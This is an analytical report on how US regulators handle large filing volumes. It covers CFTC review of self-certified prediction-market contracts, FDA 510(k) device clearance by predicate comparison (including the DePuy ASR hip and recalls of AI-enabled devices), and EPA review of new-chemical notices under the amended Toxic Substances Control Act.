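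The Commission had averaged one review every five years, so having none in about 18 months is not surprising by itself. But it also examined a much smaller share of contracts in this way than it used to. Exchanges certified roughly 500 event contracts between 2021 and 2024, according to the March notice, and the Commission reviewed two sets of them. At that rate, the 1,600 certifications of 2025 would have led to about six reviews. Either a fixed number of reviewers or a loss of interest in objecting could explain the decline.

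### The review process adopted in December

The CFTC approved a new version of Regulation 40.11 on December 4, 2026. It will take effect 60 days after publication in the Federal Register. Under its timetable, which is unchanged from the June proposal, a review must begin within 10 days of a contract's listing. The Commission sends the exchange its written concerns by day 15 of the review, and the exchange may respond by day 30, including with changes to the contract. The director of market oversight, with the general counsel's agreement, may send the Commission a recommendation by day 60, and the exchange has until day 70 to answer it. The Commission may then issue an order by day 90. EconoTimes reports that the contract may stay on the market if the Commission issues no order.

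The June proposal gave serious reasons for these steps. A prohibition takes away a product that an exchange has spent money on and traders may have planned around, so the exchange should know the case against the contract and have a chance to fix it. Written findings also give a court something to check. After losing to Kalshi, the Commission had reason to want decisions that would survive a lawsuit.

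Under the proposal, each step toward prohibiting a contract would take work. Only the Commission itself could open a review, and it would have to find in writing that the contract appeared to involve a listed activity and might be contrary to the public interest. To prohibit the contract, the Commission would have to weigh every factor it relied on and explain any departure from earlier decisions. At 2025's pace, about 44 certifications arrive in any 10-day period, and someone has to notice a troubling one and persuade the Commission to act before that certification's 10 days run out.

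The CFTC acknowledged in June that the number of filings might make individual review burdensome, but said the burden "follows from the structure Congress established." It proposed combining reviews of similar contracts, even from several exchanges, so that a single order could cover them all. It declined to prohibit whole categories before anyone had certified a contract in them, because it read the statute as covering only contracts already before it. It invited comments on allowing such advance prohibitions and on exempting defined classes of contract from individual review.

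Clearer criteria might also reduce the number of contracts that need review. The old regulation applied to contracts that "involve, relate to, or reference" a listed activity, as quoted by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb. The new one applies only where the activity determines the payout. A contract on who wins an election, for example, falls outside the category of unlawful activity because an election is not itself unlawful, even though some state laws forbid betting on one. The CFTC expects to find the overwhelming majority of contracts that pay out on terrorism, assassination or war contrary to the public interest. An exchange's lawyers can apply such a standard themselves, provided the exchange believes that ignoring it would cost more than it earned, the deterrence condition worked out earlier.

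Michael Selig, who became CFTC chairman in December 2025, said the rule gives the Commission "a durable, transparent framework" (quoted in Gayed, 2026, *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook*). *CFTC publishes first prediction markets rulemaking proposal as legal battles continue* (Marquez, 2026) reports that the proposal had met fierce opposition from gaming and financial interests. A commentary carried by Advisor Perspectives (2026) called it "a promise to make rules up later, one contract at a time," objecting that it left every listed contract provisional, open to a 90-day review on criteria that cover most of the industry's volume.

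### Whether silence now amounts to approval

Reed Shaw made nearly the opposite complaint in September. He argued that the proposal would turn the Commission's failure to review a contract into affirmative approval, and that its purpose was to keep a future Commission, perhaps under new leadership, from changing course.

A contract could already trade if the Commission did nothing, but the Commission could still review it later because the statute does not limit when a public-interest review may begin. A new chairman could have opened one on a contract that had been trading for a year. The June proposal would have removed that possibility 100 days after listing. After that, a contract could stay on the market even if it was "never subjected to review." Whether the Commission issued an order or did nothing, the proposal would have treated the result as final agency action, which people can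 challenge in court. Shaw's description of the proposal is therefore accurate.

His argument also holds for much of the final rule. EconoTimes reports the 10-day limit and the outcome when a review ends without an order, but not whether the June clause on contracts the Commission never reviews survived. Even without that clause, the 10-day limit has much of the same effect, because a later Commission cannot use this procedure against a contract if no review began in time. Whether silence also counts as legal approval, the more striking half of Shaw's claim, depends on whether the clause survived.

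The two complaints are more compatible than they seem, because a contract is provisional for its first 10 days, or until a review ends. After that, the rule largely protects it from this kind of challenge.

A future Commission could still act against a false certification or a contract that is easy to manipulate, and it could rewrite the regulation after public comment. Many event contracts expire within days, so protecting those already listed matters little. The effect on templates matters more. If the protection covers a template and every contract an exchange later makes from it, the Commission's failure to act within 10 days could protect a product line for years. If each new contract starts its own 10-day period, the Commission keeps its power but faces more deadlines than it could meet.

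Calling silence a final action could also help the agency's opponents. The Blue Sky essay points out that when the Commission merely acquiesces in a certification, it takes no final action that could be challenged, even by someone with the standing, motive and money to sue. Under the June wording, a state or a rival exchange could argue that the Commission had made a decision and must defend it. It is unclear whether a court would accept a decision with no reasons behind it.

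### States, rivals and other outside checks

States have tried to fill the gap by applying their gambling laws to prediction markets. The CFTC has backed the exchanges in court, and in October it proposed rules stating that sports, politics and culture contracts fall under its exclusive jurisdiction, as Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority* reports. Courts in Nevada, Ohio and Michigan have sided with the states, ruling that the contracts are not swaps, the kind of derivative that the CFTC oversees. Overall, though, the states have lost more often than they have won.

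The Commission has a reasonable case for a single national regulator. It also argues that a ban may only send traders to offshore markets with less supervision. But if states cannot judge these contracts and the Commission rarely does, the exchange's certification is often the only judgment anyone makes.

Exchanges may be certifying some contracts to the wrong regulator. The Blue Sky essay argues that contracts on a single company, such as whether Apple releases a new product or how many cars Tesla delivers, are probably securities. They would then belong under the Securities and Exchange Commission, which has more experience with insider trading, but exchanges certify them to the CFTC as swaps. The legal definition depends on whether an event "directly" affects a company's finances, so the exchanges may sincerely disagree. A regulator that examined the filings would have to settle the question.

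Robert Schwartz, a former CFTC general counsel, has pointed out that the statute's definition of a swap includes anything that becomes "commonly known to the trade" as one. According to the essay, this argument implies that exchanges could widen the legal definition by labeling their own products as swaps, as long as the agency doesn't object.

Rival exchanges do read these filings. Nasdaq has asked both agencies to have some of the company contracts delisted, and a subsidiary of CME has sued the CFTC over its approval of a Kalshi contract on bitcoin. Law360's *CFTC Can't Withhold Records In Chicago Exchange's Perps Suit* reports that the judge in that case ruled that the agency could not withhold records discussing the approval. The subsidiary could sue because the Commission had made a decision to challenge. Rivals also choose to contest contracts that threaten their own business, and few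 would pay lawyers to fight a contract on whether someone will say a particular word in a speech.

Prosecutors and sports leagues catch some of the remaining abuses. The Advisor Perspectives commentary mentions a soldier indicted over bets on the raid to capture Nicolás Maduro and two pitchers accused of rigging pitches that people bet on. These cases may show that enforcement after the fact works, or many more may have gone undetected.

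### Overload or unwillingness

The Commission's public statements suggest that it mostly chose not to object. In February 2026 it withdrew a 2024 proposal that would have banned whole categories of event contract. In a CFTC release (2026), Selig called the proposal the previous administration's "frolic into merit regulation." A chairman who thinks the agency should not judge whether contracts are worthwhile would probably object to few of them, however many reviewers he had.

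The new rule also suggests that lack of time is not what keeps the agency from objecting. The agency set itself a 10-day limit that is not in the statute, when an agency that wanted to object but lacked time would probably seek more. Its June proposal also kept staff from opening reviews on their own.

Some of this has an innocent explanation. The Commission says that the statute rules out bans by category and that fairness calls for its leadership to decide. The Kalshi ruling had also made prohibitions riskier to defend, so some officials may have held back because they expected to lose, rather than because they were overloaded or sympathetic to the industry.

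Some evidence also suggests that the CFTC is overloaded. It called its earlier special reviews resource-intensive, and exchanges were then filing at a tenth of the present rate or less. A smaller staff has also had to handle a rush of applications for new exchanges. But the agency has still done other work on prediction markets. Its staff read enough filings to complain about templates and incentive programs, and on December 3 the agency proposed 226 pages of rules on matters including advertising, paid influencers and the use of credit cards to fund bets. It seems willing to police how exchanges sell their contracts but reluctant to judge the contracts themselves.

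On this evidence, unwillingness explains the lack of formal objections better than overload does, though the two can reinforce each other. Leaders who do not plan to object have little reason to hire reviewers, and a successor who wanted to object would inherit the small staff and the 10-day limit.

Internal records could settle much of the question. If staff never opened most filings, or opened them only after the contracts had expired, the agency lacked capacity. If staff wrote memos recommending reviews that the Commission declined to start, the Commission lacked the will or doubted that it would win in court, and the memos might show which. Logs of requests for more information, and of filings that exchanges withdrew after those requests, would show how often the agency objected informally.

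The complaint about CME's computing-power futures suggests that outsiders could compare how the Commission treats similar contracts. If the Commission studied one exchange's contract for months while another exchange's nearly identical contract traded, it had reviewers and chose where to use them. The comparison is fair only if both exchanges self-certified or both requested approval, since a request for approval invites a longer review than a certification does.

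Another test would be to add staff. If Congress paid for 40 more reviewers and the number of objections stayed at zero, a lack of staff could hardly be the reason. Even without new funding, the new rule will provide some evidence, because each special review must begin with a written determination. A few such reviews a year, aimed at the most doubtful contracts, would suggest that the agency is short of time but willing to act.

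## Medical devices cleared by comparison with earlier ones

Unlike the CFTC, the FDA has to answer every filing. It received 4,151 510(k)s in the fiscal year ending September 2025, according to its *Performance Report to Congress*. None of those devices could go on sale without clearance, so too many filings would lead to a queue or to less thorough reviews. The queue has stayed manageable because reviewers compare each device with an earlier one, which takes far less time than judging it from scratch, and because device makers pay for most of the reviewers.

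### A bone screw goes through review

A company that has designed a bone screw with a new thread, for example, first chooses a predicate, the earlier device with which the FDA will compare the new one. Companies often pick their own previous model, and they may cite several predicates. A predicate can even date from before 1976, when Congress began to regulate devices comprehensively. It can also be a device that its maker has recalled, unless the FDA or a court forced it off the market.

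The new bone screw must have the same intended use as its predicate. If the technology differs, the difference must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the company must show with data that the new screw is at least as safe and effective. The company might, for example, bend and twist both screws in a machine until they break. Most 510(k)s include no clinical trial data.

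The FDA checks within 15 days that the filing is complete. It turned away 21% of filings at this check in fiscal 2023 but only 5% in fiscal 2024, according to the FDA's *Agenda for Quarterly Meeting on MDUFA V (FY 2023-2027) Performance* (2026). An electronic template that guides companies through the filing became mandatory on the first day of fiscal 2024, which probably explains much of the drop.

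Reviewers should tell the company by day 60 whether they found serious gaps in its filing. If they did, they send a formal request for more information, which pauses the review clock. They sent such requests for 1,976, or about two-thirds, of the 2,989 fiscal 2025 filings that had reached this stage by the end of September 2025.

The screw company might spend four months on another fatigue test. Once it responds, the reviewers have about 30 days left to decide. By June 2026 the FDA had cleared 3,234 of the 3,867 filings it accepted from fiscal 2025 and refused 143. Makers had withdrawn another 229, and the agency had deleted 157, which it usually does when a maker doesn't answer in time. The FDA's published clearance rate of 96% counts only clearances and refusals. Of all closed filings, 86% were cleared.

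The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk and exempts most of the lowest class from filing a 510(k), including tongue depressors, elastic bandages and manual stethoscopes. Some products in that class, such as surgical gloves, still need one because a failure could have serious consequences. The FDA also exempted about 1,000 types of medium-risk device in 2017. Makers of exempt devices sell on their own judgment, which is self-certification in practice, though they must still register with the FDA and report serious injuries. An exemption normally lapses if the maker gives the device a new use or a fundamentally different technology.

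In January 2021 the department that oversees the FDA proposed to exempt 83 more types of medium-risk device from review, largely because few people had reported harm from them. It withdrew the plan that April. A low number of reports is weak evidence for ending review, because review may have kept the worst versions off the market.

### What the industry pays for

In 2002, Congress first let the FDA charge device makers for reviews, under a law now known as the Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA). Every five years, the FDA and the industry negotiate a new agreement in which the industry pays fees and the FDA accepts time targets for its reviews. Congress writes the fees into law. If the FDA meets certain targets, it may collect extra money to improve further.

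The FDA sets each year's fees by weighing its resources against the number of applications it expects, as RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates* explains. The fees therefore reflect expected volume, whereas certifying 1,000 event contracts does not require an exchange to pay for anyone to read them.

In fiscal 2025 the FDA collected $420 million in device fees, up from $346 million the year before, while its device review program cost $683 million. Fees also partly offset that year's cuts to the federal workforce. In the office that reviews most devices, taxpayers funded the equivalent of 317 full-time staff in 2024 and 224 in 2025. Fee-funded staff rose from 879 to 952, so the total fell by less than 2%. The FDA made 79 of the 83 hires it had promised for the year and blamed the shortfall on a government-wide hiring freeze. Some of the 79 may have already worked at the agency, because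 the count includes employees who change jobs within it.

Michelle Tarver, who directs the FDA's device center, said in October 2025 that it was still on track to meet its review goals (Al-Faruque 2025, *Tarver*). The head of AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, agreed that reviews seemed stable, though he lacked current data on pending applications. A year later the center was on a "recruiting tear," according to RAPS's *Tarver*.

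Device filings have also been much steadier than filings for event contracts. The FDA received between 3,657 and 4,151 510(k)s in every fiscal year from 2020 to 2025. Because of this stability, the program is useful for studying the effect of targets, but it shows little about how a fee-funded regulator would handle an eightfold rise in filings.

### What a target protects

The FDA easily meets its goal of deciding 95% of 510(k)s within 90 FDA days, which exclude pauses in the review. It does worse on the total-time goal it shares with the industry.

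| Fiscal year of filing | Decided within 90 FDA days | Average FDA days | Average days with the maker | Average total days | Goal for total days | Official result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 99% | 75 | 66 | 141 | 128 | 127, met |
| 2024 | 99% | 75 | 69 | 144 | 124 | 139, missed |
| 2025 | 98% | 76 | 66 | 141 | 112 | Not final |

The official results differ from the simple averages because the agreement sets its own method of calculation. It set a different method for fiscal 2023 alone, which helps explain why that year's goal was the only one met. By the usual method, filings took 139 days in fiscal 2020, 141 in 2021, 147 in 2022 and 139 in 2024. Total time has barely changed, while the goal has become stricter. The fiscal 2025 goal will almost certainly be missed too, because that year's filings decided by June 2026 had taken an average of 141 days against a target of 112.

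The FDA attributes the missed target in 2024 to filings on hold while makers answered its questions. The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show who caused the delay. A maker may have sent a poor file, or a reviewer may have asked for something the decision did not need. The FDA audits its letters to makers, and in fiscal 2024 it found that it had stated a basis for 87% of the deficiencies it raised. The other 13% may still have been good questions, but the FDA didn't tell makers why it wanted the information.

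On June 30, 2026, the device center had 1,551 accepted 510(k)s undecided. It had accepted 3,867 from the previous fiscal year. At that rate, Little's law, which divides the number of pending files by the rate at which they arrive, gives an average stay of about 146 days, close to the published average. Only 45 of the 1,551 had passed 90 FDA days, so the backlog in the strict sense was small despite the long average stay.

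Decisions also bunch just before the deadline. Among fiscal 2025 filings, about 40% of decisions came between day 85 and day 90 on the FDA's clock. First substantive responses also bunch, between days 57 and 60. For drugs, Carpenter and colleagues linked approvals just before a deadline to later safety problems. Device reviewers can stop the clock by asking a question, which may reduce this risk, but they usually do so around day 60. A reviewer who has doubts on day 88 has less room to do so.

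A center-wide average can hide an overloaded office. The office for heart and blood-vessel devices decided 93% of its fiscal 2025 filings within 90 FDA days, below the 95% goal, while the whole center reached 98%. It also refused 13% of the filings it decided, up from 8% the year before. The office may have received weaker or more complicated filings, which would explain both the delays and the refusals. These figures don't suggest that it coped by clearing devices with less scrutiny.

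Work without a strict target is more vulnerable to delay. By the end of fiscal 2025, the FDA had missed none of that year's review goals, though most were still open. It missed four of 18 other commitments. It published a financial plan and a report on international cooperation, each about four months late. These failures are minor, but they are consistent with managers protecting the targets that matter most. AdvaMed's chief made a similar distinction in 2025, when he told Al-Faruque that the policy side was "a different question." Policy staff write the guidance on what evidence companies should submit, so delays in their work can lead to worse filings later.

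The pandemic put the program under much greater strain. The FDA moved staff to emergency authorizations for tests and other COVID-19 products, and ordinary reviews slowed. It closed some Pre-Submissions (companies' requests for advice before filing) without giving feedback, and let makers take longer to answer questions. The effects were still visible in the fiscal 2023 figures for high-risk devices that need full premarket approval, which had a three-year average of 302 days against a goal of 290.

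No target in the agreement measures whether the FDA cleared the right devices. Such a target would be hard to write, because nobody knows on day 90 whether clearing a device is the right decision. But without one, a reviewer who spends an extra week on a worrying test result risks missing a measured goal, and the agreement doesn't measure the benefit of the extra scrutiny.

### The draft terms for 2028 to 2032

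The present agreement ends in September 2027. The FDA's draft of the next one, *MDUFA Performance Goals and Procedures, Fiscal Years 2028 Through 2032*, would keep the goal of deciding 95% of 510(k)s within 90 FDA days. The goal for total time would rise to 128 days in fiscal 2028, then fall by four days a year to 112 in 2032, the same goal the program had set for 2025. Meeting the 2032 goal would require cutting the present average by about 20%.

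FDA officials said the new deal would focus more on consistency between reviews and on domestic priorities than on speed, according to RAPS's *MDUFA VI deal promises to boost domestic priorities, review consistency*. One target, which concerns quality, would require the FDA to state its basis for 95% of the deficiencies it raises in the major types of filing, up from a goal of 80% in fiscal 2024. This should make the FDA's requests easier to answer, but it would not help catch problems that a reviewer missed.

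The draft also contains an explicit rule for overload. The FDA would answer 90% of Pre-Submissions within 70 days, or sooner if a meeting is due, but only for the first 5,000 a year. Beyond that number, it would still intend to give timely advice on certain high-priority devices and would answer the rest "as resources permit." The cap is about a fifth higher than the 4,198 Pre-Submissions that counted toward the goal in fiscal 2025. This is an honest way to ration staff time, since companies know in advance which commitment the FDA will relax. However, the FDA may lose some of the time it saves if companies that get no early advice send in 510(k)s that need more questions.

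Congress still has to pass the new fees. A senior FDA official did not expect the midterm elections to interfere, according to RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*.

### How much time comparison saves

In fiscal 2025 the FDA spent an average of 104 staff hours on each 510(k) and 2,077 on each application for premarket approval, which high-risk devices need. At 2,088 paid hours per employee per year, the year's 510(k)s took the work of about 207 full-time employees. If each 510(k) had taken as many hours as a premarket approval application, the FDA would have needed more than 4,100 employees, several times the staff of its main review office.

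This overstates the savings somewhat, because a full review of a bone screw would be shorter than one of a new heart valve. A better comparison may be the De Novo process, for new low- and medium-risk devices that have no predicate. Those reviews took an average of 717 hours, nearly seven times as long as a 510(k). But De Novo devices are also more novel, so the lack of a predicate probably explains only part of that difference.

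Reviews under the 510(k) process have not obviously become less thorough over the decades. In *Medtronic v. Lohr*, a 1996 case about a failed pacemaker wire, the Supreme Court cited average review times of 20 hours for a 510(k) and 1,200 for a premarket approval. Later figures for a 510(k) are about five times as high. The two sets of figures may count hours differently, but that probably doesn't explain all of the increase. Fees seem to have paid for more work on each filing as well as faster decisions.

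A predicate saves time because reviewers can take much for granted. If surgeons have used a titanium screw for ten years, reviewers of a similar screw with a new thread can accept that the body tolerates titanium and concentrate on the thread. This shortcut is sound when the predicate has a good record and the reviewers know about it. It is weaker when the predicate reached the market only a year earlier and was itself cleared by comparison.

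### How small differences add up

Suppose 4% of the original screws fail within five years, and the tests at each step can miss an increase of up to one percentage point. The second screw might then have a failure rate of 5% and still pass. The third, which the FDA compares with the second, might have a rate of 6%. If *p* is the original failure rate and *m* is the largest increase the tests can miss, the rate after *n* steps can be as high as *p* + *n* × *m*. After ten steps it could be 14%, even if every comparison was done correctly. A product line renewed every five years would have had ten generations since 1976.

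That is the worst case, because engineers usually try to improve a device and surgeons stop buying one that visibly fails. But quality can drift along a chain even without a bias toward worse devices. If each step is equally likely to make the device a little better or a little worse, the typical distance from the original grows with the square root of the number of steps, so it is three times as large after nine steps as after one. Some chains will end with a device much better than the original and others with one much worse, and the FDA's comparison with the latest predicate doesn't show which.

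Companies can also combine features from several predicates. A new screw may have the same coating as one earlier screw and the same thread as another, even if no patient has ever received the two together. The FDA does not let a company take the intended use from one predicate and the technology from another. It can ask for tests of the combination, but these may miss a problem that no one thought to look for.

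### The ancestry of a metal-on-metal hip

The best-known example is the ASR XL, an artificial hip made by DePuy, a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary. Most artificial hips have a metal or ceramic ball that turns in a plastic-lined cup. Both surfaces of the ASR XL were metal, which was meant to reduce wear. DePuy began selling it in the United States in 2005, after a 510(k) clearance that required no clinical trial.

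Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, traced the device's predicates through FDA records and found 95 earlier devices spanning more than five decades. The oldest metal-on-metal hips in the line predated the 1976 law, and surgeons had largely abandoned that design in favor of plastic cups.

The cup came from another DePuy product, a hip resurfacing system, in which the surgeon caps the head of the patient's thigh bone instead of replacing it. That system needed premarket approval in the United States and never received it. DePuy joined a version of the cup to a conventional stem and obtained clearance for the combination as a total hip replacement. Each part resembled an accepted earlier device, but the combination had no long record of use. The cup was shallower than most, so the ball was more likely to press on the cup's edge and shed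 metal particles into the surrounding tissue.

DePuy recalled the ASR hips in August 2010. Data from the British registry of joint replacements showed that about 13% of patients with the ASR XL had needed another operation within five years, several times the usual rate. By the time of the recall, surgeons had implanted about 93,000 ASR hips worldwide, counting both versions. In 2013 the company agreed to pay about $2.5 billion to settle the claims of some 8,000 American patients.

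A full review might not have prevented all of this, because a trial of a few hundred patients over two years could easily have missed failures that mostly came later. But a full review would have required a study of the combination in people, and reviewers would have had to judge whether it was safe, not merely whether it resembled earlier devices.

Metal-on-metal hips also reached patients through a gap in the transition to the 1976 law. They belonged to the highest risk class, but older types of high-risk device could use the 510(k) process until the FDA formally called for full applications, which it did for these hips only in 2016. The FDA had decades to close the gap, so the case partly reflects unfinished regulatory work, which has no review target to keep it from being postponed.

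### Recalled predicates and later recalls

Judging whether chains of predicates are dangerous in general takes evidence from more than one famous failure. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia, Dhruva, Caraballo and colleagues, 2023) examined 510(k) devices that had Class I recalls between 2017 and 2021. Class I is the FDA's most serious category, for devices with a reasonable chance of causing grave injury or death. Among the devices whose predicates the researchers could identify, about 44% descended from a device that had also had a Class I recall.

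Of 265 devices cleared by comparison with a predicate that had a Class I recall, 50 (19%) later had a Class I recall of their own. The 265 devices' risk of such a recall was 6.4 times that of matched devices whose predicates had none (95% confidence interval, 3.6 to 11.4).

Everhart, Sen, Stern and colleagues (2023) studied a much broader group in *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices Receiving 510(k) Clearance*. They used software to extract the predicates of about 35,000 devices cleared between 2003 and 2018. Roughly one device in nine later had a Class I recall or a Class II recall, which covers less serious or less likely harm. Devices were more likely to have such a recall if their predicates had unresolved recalls at the time of clearance.

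Both studies found an association, which could have several causes. The worrying explanation is that a new device may inherit its predicate's flaw. But companies often cite their own products, so the two devices may share a factory, a supplier or a careless quality department. Infusion pumps and ventilators also have more serious recalls than bandages do, and they cite other pumps and ventilators. Matching reduces this last problem but can't remove it. A recall may even lead to a safer successor if the maker redesigns the faulty part and cites the old model only because it is the most similar device.

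The cause matters less for deciding which filings deserve more scrutiny than for judging the law. An overloaded reviewer could reasonably look harder at any device with a recalled predicate, because a recall is easy to check for and seems to predict trouble. In a 2023 draft guidance, the FDA advised companies to prefer predicates without design-related recalls or unresolved safety problems, but the statute still allows a voluntarily recalled device to serve as a predicate.

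### What recall rates can settle

The FDA and the device industry have long replied that most cleared devices are never recalled. Ralph Hall, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, examined serious recalls from 2005 to 2009 and found that more than 99.5% of 510(k) filings had not led to one. He also concluded that more than half of the serious recalls arose from problems after a device reached the market, such as manufacturing errors, which no design review could have caught.

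Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011) studied the same years in *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* and drew nearly the opposite lesson. Of 113 serious recalls, 80 involved devices cleared through a 510(k), 21 involved devices with premarket approval, and 8 involved exempt devices. Critics concluded that the FDA was letting dangerous devices through the easier process.

Both sets of figures can be right. The 510(k) route accounts for most serious recalls largely because it accounts for the vast majority of devices the FDA reviews. A fair comparison requires the share of devices recalled on each route. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon, Norrell and colleagues, 2021) reports that makers had recalled about 11% of the devices cleared between 2008 and 2017 and 27% of those given premarket approval in the same period. The FDA reserves premarket approval for devices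 that keep people alive or could kill them, and doctors watch those devices more closely, so the higher recall rate does not mean that more review makes devices worse.

A low recall rate is evidence that the process doesn't routinely clear seriously harmful devices, but it is weaker evidence that the devices work well. A device can be useless without being recalled, and a maker can't act on a pattern of injuries until it notices one. American hospitals had no national hip registry comparable to Britain's when the ASR XL was on sale. Recall counts also give a product used by 200 patients the same weight as one used by 90,000. If 0.5% of 4,000 clearances a year lead to serious recalls, 20 devices are affected, and the harm depends almost entirely on which devices they are.

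A recall does not always mean that review failed. The term covers software updates and corrected labels as well as devices that surgeons must remove. A conscientious company may also recall devices sooner and more often than a careless one that leaves faults in place. A rise in recalls could therefore mean worse devices or better detection.

An Institute of Medicine committee concluded in a 2011 report that the 510(k) process was never designed to establish that a device is safe and effective, and recommended replacing it. The committee did not claim that cleared devices were generally unsafe, because the available data were insufficient to judge either way. The FDA kept the process. Registries that follow patients by device model would provide better evidence, because researchers could compare each generation of an implant with the previous one and with the original.

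### Devices that contain AI

The FDA has authorized more than 1,000 devices that use AI, most of them for reading medical images and nearly all through the 510(k) process. Reviewers can learn less from a predicate about such software than about a bone screw. Two programs with the same stated purpose can be trained on data from different patients, so they may fail on different people. Equivalent average accuracy on one set of scans doesn't show that both will work at a hospital with older machines.

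*FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Medical Devices and Their 510(k) Predicate Networks* (Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger, 2023) maps the predicates of AI devices. More than a third of the devices had a first predicate that contained no AI. In radiology, the task often changed along the chain, so software for one task could trace its clearance back to software for another. This is the same drift as in the bone-screw example, but AI products change much faster. It doesn't prove that any of these devices is unsafe, since reviewers may have demanded new performance data at each change.

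Early recalls give some reason for concern. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) examined 950 devices authorized through November 2024. Makers had recalled 60 of them in 182 separate events, about 43% of which came within a year of authorization. Wrong measurements or diagnoses were the most common cause. Devices with no reported clinical validation were more likely to be recalled.

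About 6% of the AI devices were recalled, a lower share than among devices in general, but many had been on sale for only a year or two. Publicly traded companies accounted for about half of the devices and more than 90% of the recall events. Lee and colleagues suggest that investor pressure may push such companies to launch too early. Large companies also have more customers to find faults, and the recall data alone can't distinguish between the two explanations. Clinical validation before clearance might catch some of these errors, but each study would add to the maker's costs and to the 104 hours reviewers now spend on a typical file.

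## New chemicals in the United States before and after a required finding

The EPA has had to answer every notice of a new chemical since June 22, 2016, when Congress amended the Toxic Substances Control Act. Companies now send less than half as many notices as they did in the first full year under the amended law, but the EPA still has more than 400 undecided.

### The change of default rule

A company that wants to make or import a new chemical files a premanufacture notice, which describes the substance, how the company will make it and how people might be exposed. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the old rule in *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023). Under that rule, the company could start production after 90 days unless the EPA had found an unreasonable risk and acted on it. Because companies could proceed without an EPA decision,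 the EPA didn't have to review every chemical in full. It screened the notices, concentrated on the chemicals most likely to be dangerous and dropped about 80% from further review.

The amended law kept the 90-day review period, but a company can no longer start making a new chemical when that period ends unless the EPA has made a finding. The EPA says this raised its workload about fivefold, because it used to make findings on 20% of notices and now makes them on all.

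That estimate counts findings rather than hours, so it leaves out the time the EPA spent screening the chemicals it dropped. If screening took a tenth as long as a full review, 100 notices used to take as much work as 28 full reviews and now take as much as 100, which is 3.6 times the work. Even that is a large increase for a program whose budget barely changed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Fees to Administer Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026), the EPA allocated $58.6 million to chemical review in fiscal 2014 and an average of $59.7 million a year from 2016 to 2022. That money also paid for reviews of chemicals already in use.

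### From notice to finding

If a company invents a new detergent for cleaning factory equipment, its notice goes through the 13 steps described in GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025). Staff first check, within three days, that the notice is complete, and the 90-day review begins once it passes. Chemists check whether the substance is already on the national inventory. Other specialists estimate how quickly it breaks down in a stream and how toxic it is to fish and to people, often using models because nobody has run the laboratory tests.

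Engineers then estimate how much detergent will escape from the plant and how much will reach workers, and exposure assessors estimate how much will reach the public. Risk assessors must wait for those estimates before they can calculate, for example, whether the concentration in a river would be high enough to harm fish. A case manager discusses the results and possible safeguards with the company and presents the case to EPA managers, who decide on a finding.

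A shortage of one kind of specialist can delay the whole review. In June 2022 the EPA's New Chemicals Division had two human health assessors.

The law allows five findings. If the EPA finds that the detergent is "not likely to present an unreasonable risk," the company may start production without restrictions. The EPA issues an order if it finds instead that the chemical presents an unreasonable risk, that it may present one, that there is too little information to judge, or that production and exposure will be substantial. Most orders allow production under conditions, such as protective equipment for workers or limits on releases to water, but some require tests first or ban the chemical.

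By August 2025 the EPA had closed 2,321 notices under the amended law. It allowed 34% of the chemicals without restrictions and 45% with them, and companies withdrew 20% of the notices. The agency ordered only 23 chemicals held back or banned, and a federal appeals court threw out nine of those orders.

Of the notices that companies did not withdraw, 57% ended in restrictions or a ban. Before 2016, about 80% of new chemicals went to market without any finding. Unless new chemicals have become much more dangerous, the EPA would now restrict many that it used to drop from review. The harm this prevents is hard to measure because no registry tracks people exposed to a particular chemical the way Britain's registry tracks patients with a particular hip implant.

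### Fewer notices and a lasting queue

The EPA's tables show how many notices it has received and how many it has closed since June 2016, and the difference is the number still open.

| Fiscal year | Notices received | Reviews completed, including withdrawals | Allowed without restrictions | Open at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 450 | 485 | 80 | 423 |
| 2018 | 413 | 262 | 42 | 574 |
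| 2019 | 202 | 402 | 267 | 374 |
| 2020 | 194 | 319 | 177 | 249 |
| 2021 | 237 | 184 | 79 | 302 |
| 2022 | 229 | 147 | 34 | 384 |
| 2023 | 200 | 145 | 20 | 439 |
| 2024 | 192 | 216 | 40 | 415 |

Between fiscal 2017 and 2024, the number of notices the EPA received fell by 57%, and the number of reviews it completed fell by 55%. The EPA still has not caught up because each filing takes more work, which can overload a regulator even when filings decline.

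Much of the queue dates from the change in the law. The EPA entered fiscal 2017 with 458 open notices, including those it already had when Congress acted and those that arrived over the next three months. From then until August 2025, it received 2,255 notices and completed 2,286, so it roughly kept pace with new notices for almost nine years but did not clear the original backlog.

The queue shrank to about 249 notices in September 2020. Filings had halved by then, and 62% of the reviews the EPA completed in fiscal 2019 and 2020 allowed the chemical without restrictions. In 2022 and 2023 the share was 18%, and the queue grew again. The statute was the same throughout, and the figures don't show whether the EPA reviewed too lightly in the first period or too cautiously in the second. Stricter review also takes more work, because the EPA has to draft the terms of each order and discuss them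 with the company.

Filings probably fell for several reasons. The sharpest drop in notices came in fiscal 2019, the first year of a new $16,000 fee. The EPA raised the fee to $37,000 in 2024, with a large discount for small businesses, and acknowledges that higher fees generally go with fewer notices. *The TSCA Backlog* (2026), from the American Chemistry Council, the industry's main trade group, instead links the decline to the amended law and uncertainty about review times. If long waits do discourage companies from filing, overload can itself reduce the number of notices, which in turn eases the overload.

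### How many notices are late

GAO found that from 2017 to 2022, the EPA typically finished fewer than 10% of its reviews within 90 days. Depending on the year, between 53% and 90% took more than 180 days. One in ten of the notices filed in 2018 was still open in May 2022.

EPA officials nevertheless told GAO that they did not consider these deadlines missed, because companies had voluntarily suspended the review clock in almost every case. The EPA found only 22 late decisions without a suspension and attributed them to data-entry errors. It had used its formal power to extend a review only once, because of a government shutdown. A formal extension comes with published reasons and a possible lawsuit, and a voluntary suspension avoids both.

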